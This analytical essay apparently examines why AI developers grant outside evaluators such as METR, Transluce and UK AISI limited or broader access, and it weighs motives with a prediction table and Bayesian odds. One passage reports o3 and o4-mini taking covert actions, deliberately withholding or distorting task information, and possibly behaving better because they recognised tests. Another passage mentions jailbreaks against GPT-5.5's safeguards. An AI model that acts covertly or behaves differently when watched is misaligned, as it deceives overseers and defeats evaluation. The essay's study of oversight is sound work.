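Charnock and colleagues also list "reputational damage if concerning model behaviours became public" as a security risk, alongside the theft of model weights. Stolen weights can hurt everyone, while an embarrassing finding mainly hurts the developer and may help the public. A company that says it limits access for security reasons could be referring to either risk.

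Evaluators, as well as developers, can be the reason a test is shallow. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. For example, an evaluator may not want to share its test questions, because the developer could train a model on them.

If developers limited access because they feared leaks, rather than because they had little reason to give it, they should give more to evaluators with better security. METR takes advice from outside security experts and has its defences tested and audited at least once a year (METR, 2026). Anthropic did give METR more access, but a month later OpenAI offered it one training run. Either OpenAI feared something that METR's security doesn't address, or it wanted less from METR in the first place.

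### The reasons companies give

OpenAI's public reasons for giving outsiders access are mostly to learn from them and to build trust. In its 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI wrote that outsiders "protect against blind spots" and against "self-confirmation", and that inviting them should foster trust in its own tests. Altman told a conference on the day of the November pilots that outside opinions on safety would be "increasingly important and valuable", NPR reports. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) hints at a further motive. The company hopes its advice will "help inform emerging standards", and a company that helps write a standard is less likely to fail it.

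According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic justified METR's placement when announcing it by saying that it could not publish everything about its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. It would therefore let evaluators see a lot, and they would give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic compared this arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks.

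The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's independence from Anthropic, because examiners work for a regulator and the bank can neither choose them nor send them away. In Anthropic's favor, METR can publish, whereas examiners' reports on a bank are confidential in the United States.

Companies have good reason to talk about learning and trust whatever their motives, so these statements are weak evidence of what motivates them. Their conduct only partly matches what they say. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a January proposal for third-party audits, says that evaluators rarely if ever received training data, chains of thought, model internals or even basic documentation, although developers acknowledged that such information mattered to their confidence in their safeguards. The claim about chains of thought was already too strong, since OpenAI had let several GPT-5 testers read them.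 The rest of the criticism is fair, because if a developer needs certain records to judge whether a model is safe, an outsider needs them too.

### What each incentive would lead a company to do

A company that wants to **learn about risks** would pick the most skilled testers it could find, including ones who had embarrassed it before. It would give them as much access as the question required, bring them in while there was still time to retrain the model, and ask them to check the fix. It wouldn't much care who published what, because it would learn as much from a private report as from a public one.

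If a company put **secrets and control** first, it would admit few people, vet them, object if they also worked for a rival, and keep their access shallow and short. Its publication terms would depend on which it cared about more, because a right to redact is enough to protect a trade secret, but a company needs a right of approval to control an evaluator's conclusions.

A developer seeking **goodwill with governments** would give access to the government's own testers, or to evaluators whom officials respect. It would offer whatever depth of access officials asked for, at about the time they were deciding on rules. It would share the results with officials but wouldn't need to publish them.

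A company that wants **trust** has a harder problem, because an endorsement means little if the company could have suppressed an unfavourable finding. Some readers will be satisfied that METR tested the model, but a large investor's lawyers will ask what METR was free to say. We would therefore expect the company to choose evaluators with a reputation to lose, announce the access prominently, time it around launches, scandals and share sales, and give up its veto over publication where careful readers would check for one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) values third-party assessment for its freedom from "commercial and contractual entanglement" with developers, and distinguishes it from the work of "second-party contractors". By that standard, much of the outside testing since 2023 was second-party.

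A company seeking **recruitment and useful research** would select promising newcomers, steer them towards topics near its own work and encourage them to publish. Public models would usually be enough, and launch dates wouldn't matter. The company might give an established research partner more access. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a training method it gained from working with Apollo. The two trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about a written rule against scheming before they acted. The rate of covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to the task, fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Rare but serious failures remained, and the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests.

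A developer motivated by **legal compliance** would do as little as the law allows. It would choose an evaluator who just meets the rule's requirements, give that evaluator the minimum depth of access and time, start close to the legal deadline, and publish only what the law demands.

The table compares these predictions with what developers did between 2023 and early December 2026. Some cells list both actions that fit the prediction and actions that don't, because companies behaved differently.

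| Incentive | Selection | Depth | Timing | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about risks | **Fit:** METR and Apollo, both skilled and critical | **Fit:** versions without safeguards. **Misfit:** model internals rarely shared | **Fit:** UK AISI's months on ChatGPT agent. **Misfit:** one-week tests before a launch | **No evidence:** compatible with any terms |
| Secrets and control | **Fit:** OpenAI vets Transluce's staff. **Misfit:** METR works at two rivals | **Fit:** training data and internals rarely shared. **Misfit:** METR at Anthropic | **Fit:** two days planned for the Hugging Face inquiry. **Misfit:** Apollo's four months | **Fit:** OpenAI's approval right in 2025. **Misfit:** METR at Anthropic |
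| Goodwill with governments | **Fit:** CAISI and UK AISI. **Misfit:** METR's spring pilot | **Fit:** CAISI frequently gets models with reduced safeguards | **Fit:** Meta in summer 2026. **Misfit:** METR's spring pilot | **No evidence:** the CAISI agreements are unpublished |
| Trust | **Fit:** METR, known for refusing the companies' money | **Fit:** METR at Anthropic. **Misfit:** OpenAI's pilots fell short of its pledge | **Fit:** the September pledges followed the summer's incidents. **Misfit:** METR's spring pilot | **Fit:** METR at Anthropic. **Misfit:** SecureBio at Anthropic |
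| Recruitment and useful research | **Fit:** the fellowships. **Misfit:** government institutes | **Fit:** fellows mostly use public or open models | **Fit:** fellowships run separately from launches | **Fit:** most Anthropic fellows publish |
| Legal compliance | **Misfit:** Meta refused the EU Code but used eight testers | **Misfit:** American law required no outside access | **Misfit:** most access came before any duty | **Misfit:** no law made Anthropic drop its veto over METR |

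Some cells in the table are more informative than others, so counting the fits in each row would be a mistake. Recruitment has the fewest mismatches because it explains one small channel very well and has little bearing on the others. Learning does not fit the depth of access as well, but this could be because a company that wants outsiders to study its model's internals may still fear the theft of its weights.

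Constraints of that kind do less to explain what happened with a test in spring 2026. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI said its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak, but UK AISI could not run proper tests of the final version. A year earlier, OpenAI had let the same institute attack each new version of its safeguards, so the secrecy objection had apparently been manageable. A technical fault or a tight schedule might explain the difference. But if OpenAI's main aim had been to learn whether the fix worked, it would have had a strong reason to wait for UK AISI's tests.

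### Why did Anthropic give up its veto over METR?

Anthropic asked for strict editorial control as late as 5 October, then announced ten days later that METR could publish without approval. On the face of it, this reversal is the hardest fact to reconcile with the view that developers put control first.

Anthropic gave up less in this concession than it seems to have. Its redaction right protects its secrets about as well as a veto would, so it lost only the power to stop an unwelcome conclusion. By then it also had a good idea of what METR's conclusions looked like, so it may not have expected to need that power. METR's *Featured Research* lists four published projects on Anthropic's safety work between October 2025 and May 2026. For its reviews of the February risk report, METR had seen a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version. Anthropic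 had let METR's criticisms appear while it still had a veto.

Trust explains why Anthropic wanted to make the concession, while repeated dealings explain only why METR was a safe choice. Amodei had a public promise to keep, and METR's approval would have been worth much less to investors or officials if Anthropic could have stopped it from expressing disapproval. METR also had bargaining power, because few other evaluators have its reputation and it doesn't depend on Anthropic's money.

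The wish to learn from outsiders probably played a part too. Infobae reports that Anthropic's staff are allowed to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, apart from a few protected categories. A company that wanted only a respected name on a report wouldn't need to let its staff talk so freely.

SecureBio lacks the freedom to publish without prior restriction, which Anthropic itself lists among the four things an outside evaluator of frontier models needs, along with expertise, independence and sufficient access. SecureBio's subject is more dangerous than METR's, but redactions could deal with that. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic values control and will give it up when it gets enough in return. It had more to gain from METR's independence than from SecureBio's, because more people were watching METR.

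Anthropic let METR publish the alarming conclusion of its November report on faster research at the company, but redacted much of the evidence, including, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes, the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. This suggests that Anthropic was more worried about revealing secrets to rivals than about controlling bad news, since a company mainly worried about bad news would have fought over the conclusion. The evidence is not clear-cut, though, because rapid progress may be good news for shareholders even though it is bad news for the public.

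### Why admit evaluators and then stop them from publishing?

Transluce can study at least one of OpenAI's internal-only models but cannot publish any result about it. OpenAI may still want to know what Transluce finds, because it can learn just as much from an unpublished report.

Secrecy might help OpenAI learn about problems. An engineer who expects every remark to be published will choose words carefully, so an assessor who promises confidentiality may hear about problems sooner. Hospitals and airlines collect confidential reports of near misses for this reason. The argument only partly applies to OpenAI, because the company also controls which employees Apollo may talk to, which makes it harder to learn anything unexpected.

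Under Transluce's terms, the barred findings will still go to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors whether OpenAI keeps to its nonprofit mission, quotes testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that the company had not pushed back. The testimony does not link any delay to an outside evaluator's finding, and the coalition complains that it does not know when or why the committee stepped in. It also sees warning signs that the nonprofit's oversight of the company is less independent than it should be.

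A company that put learning first could therefore accept Transluce's publication terms. Wanting to learn explains why OpenAI admitted Transluce, but another incentive must explain why it limited Transluce to six weeks and a selection of OpenAI's tests, with no right to further access. A company eager to find its own blind spots would be reluctant to choose where outsiders look.

### One evaluator and three sets of terms

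OpenAI's dealings with METR in 2026 are hard to explain by a constant motive, because the terms of publication varied. In May, METR published the Frontier Risk Report, which OpenAI could redact but not veto. On 26 June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol and disclosed that OpenAI's "comms and legal team required review and approval of this post". In August, the report on the Hugging Face attack came out on terms broadly similar to those in May.

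In June, OpenAI gave METR deep access: the final model, a version without its usual guardrails, the raw chain of thought, and updated answers to questions from the spring pilot. But it still wanted the final say over what METR wrote.

The communications team's involvement may be only weak evidence of image management, because such teams review almost everything that a large company has to approve, however harmless. It is still some evidence, because lawyers can check a text for trade secrets and it is less obvious what a press officer adds.

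Another possible explanation is that OpenAI's lawyers wrote the approval clause years earlier and nobody reconsidered it for a routine test. METR worked under what it calls a "standard NDA" in June, whereas the parties had negotiated special terms for the other two projects. If that is what happened, the presence of such a clause is weak evidence of what OpenAI's leaders want today. Removing one is better evidence, because someone had to decide to do it.

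### How much does a ban on publication reveal?

The ban on results about internal-only models could have come from a security motive, meaning that OpenAI mainly wants to stop rivals and attackers from learning what it has built. It could also have come from an image motive, meaning that OpenAI mainly wants to keep bad news from the public. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which the ban should shift belief between the two:

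odds after = odds before × (chance of the ban under the security motive ÷ chance of the ban under the image motive)

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose an observer initially gives each motive a 50% chance. A company worried about security might have an 80% chance of wanting such a ban. A company worried about its image might have a 60% chance, since it could settle for weaker control. Seeing the ban moves the odds from 1:1 to 4:3, so the observer's belief in the security motive rises from 50% to 57%. The ban should therefore barely change anyone's mind about the motive, whether they find it damning or reassuring.

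The result also depends on the contract's other terms. OpenAI can already ask Transluce to redact trade secrets, so a company worried only about security might have thought a complete ban unnecessary. If the observer lowers the chance of a ban under the security motive to 50% and raises it under the image motive to 70%, belief in the security motive falls to 42%. A defender of OpenAI would answer that redactions aren't enough, because any published result reveals that the model exists and roughly what it can do. Both positions are reasonable, so belief in the security motive could end up above or below 50%.

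Whether OpenAI lifts the ban when it releases the model would be better evidence of its motive. A model's secrets lose much of their value once the model is on sale, but an embarrassing result would still be embarrassing. Lifting the ban at release would therefore suggest that OpenAI was protecting secrets, while keeping it would suggest that OpenAI was avoiding embarrassment. It isn't clear from Transluce's published terms whether the ban ends at release.

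| What the observer learns | Chance under security motive | Chance under image motive | Belief in security motive afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ban exists | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| OpenAI then lifts it on release | 90% | 60% | 67% |
| OpenAI instead keeps it after release | 10% | 40% | 25% |

The last two rows start from the 57% in the first. If the ban stayed in place after the secret was out, that would be much stronger evidence for the image motive than the ban itself is for either motive. The calculation assumes that one motive was the main one, but OpenAI's managers could easily have had both.

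### Objections to inferring motives

A company's choice of evaluator may not show much, because there are so few to choose from. METR appears in most of the important cases, and a developer that wants an independent view of its agents has few other places to go. The selection column in the table of predictions therefore deserves little weight. The shortage matters less for depth, timing and publication, which the two sides can still negotiate when there is only one candidate. It even helps with comparisons, because when METR gets different terms from two companies, or from one company in two different months, its skill can't be the reason.

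Unseen contracts are a more serious problem. xAI named no outside tester for Grok 4.1, so it looks closed, but METR lists xAI among the companies that have given it access and free use of their models. The public can't tell how deep that access was or what xAI asked for in return. Companies also like to announce generous terms, so the contracts that stay private are probably stricter on average, and the public record probably understates how much developers want control. Evaluators can partly fix this by disclosing their terms. Transluce's terms are the most useful evidence on OpenAI's pilots because it published the unflattering ones.

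People within a developer have different motives. A safety researcher wants to find the blind spots, a lawyer wants nothing to leak, and a press officer wants no bad headlines. The contract is whatever they could agree on, and it may match none of their wishes. That is a good objection to statements such as "OpenAI wants secrecy", but an outsider can still ask whose concerns usually win. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had the final say over METR's text, whatever the company's researchers thought of it. Such a pattern may not last, however. If Korbak was one of the people arguing for openness, OpenAI's position could have changed when he left, even if nobody who stayed changed their mind.

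The hardest objection to answer is that safety and self-interest often favor the same choice. Preventing another Hugging Face attack, for example, would protect strangers and also protect OpenAI from lawsuits. Only cases where the two motives conflict can show which one drove a decision, and few are on record. Anthropic's decision to let METR publish its warning just before the share sale is one of the better examples, though the conflict is not clear-cut. Even when the act is good, the motive helps predict whether it will continue, because a company that gives outsiders access only while this serves its interests will stop when its interests change.

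Finally, these predictions came after the events, and anyone who knows the outcome can word a prediction to fit it. Trust is the easiest of the six to fit to any outcome, because a company that wants to be trusted might publish bad news to seem honest or hide it to seem safe. A fairer test is to make predictions before the evidence arrives, which is still possible for Transluce's promised account of the requests that OpenAI declined. If OpenAI is mainly protecting secrets, it should have declined mostly requests about model design and training methods, including requests for records that would make it look good. If it is mainly protecting its image, it should have declined mostly requests for records of failures, including ones that would be useless to a competitor.
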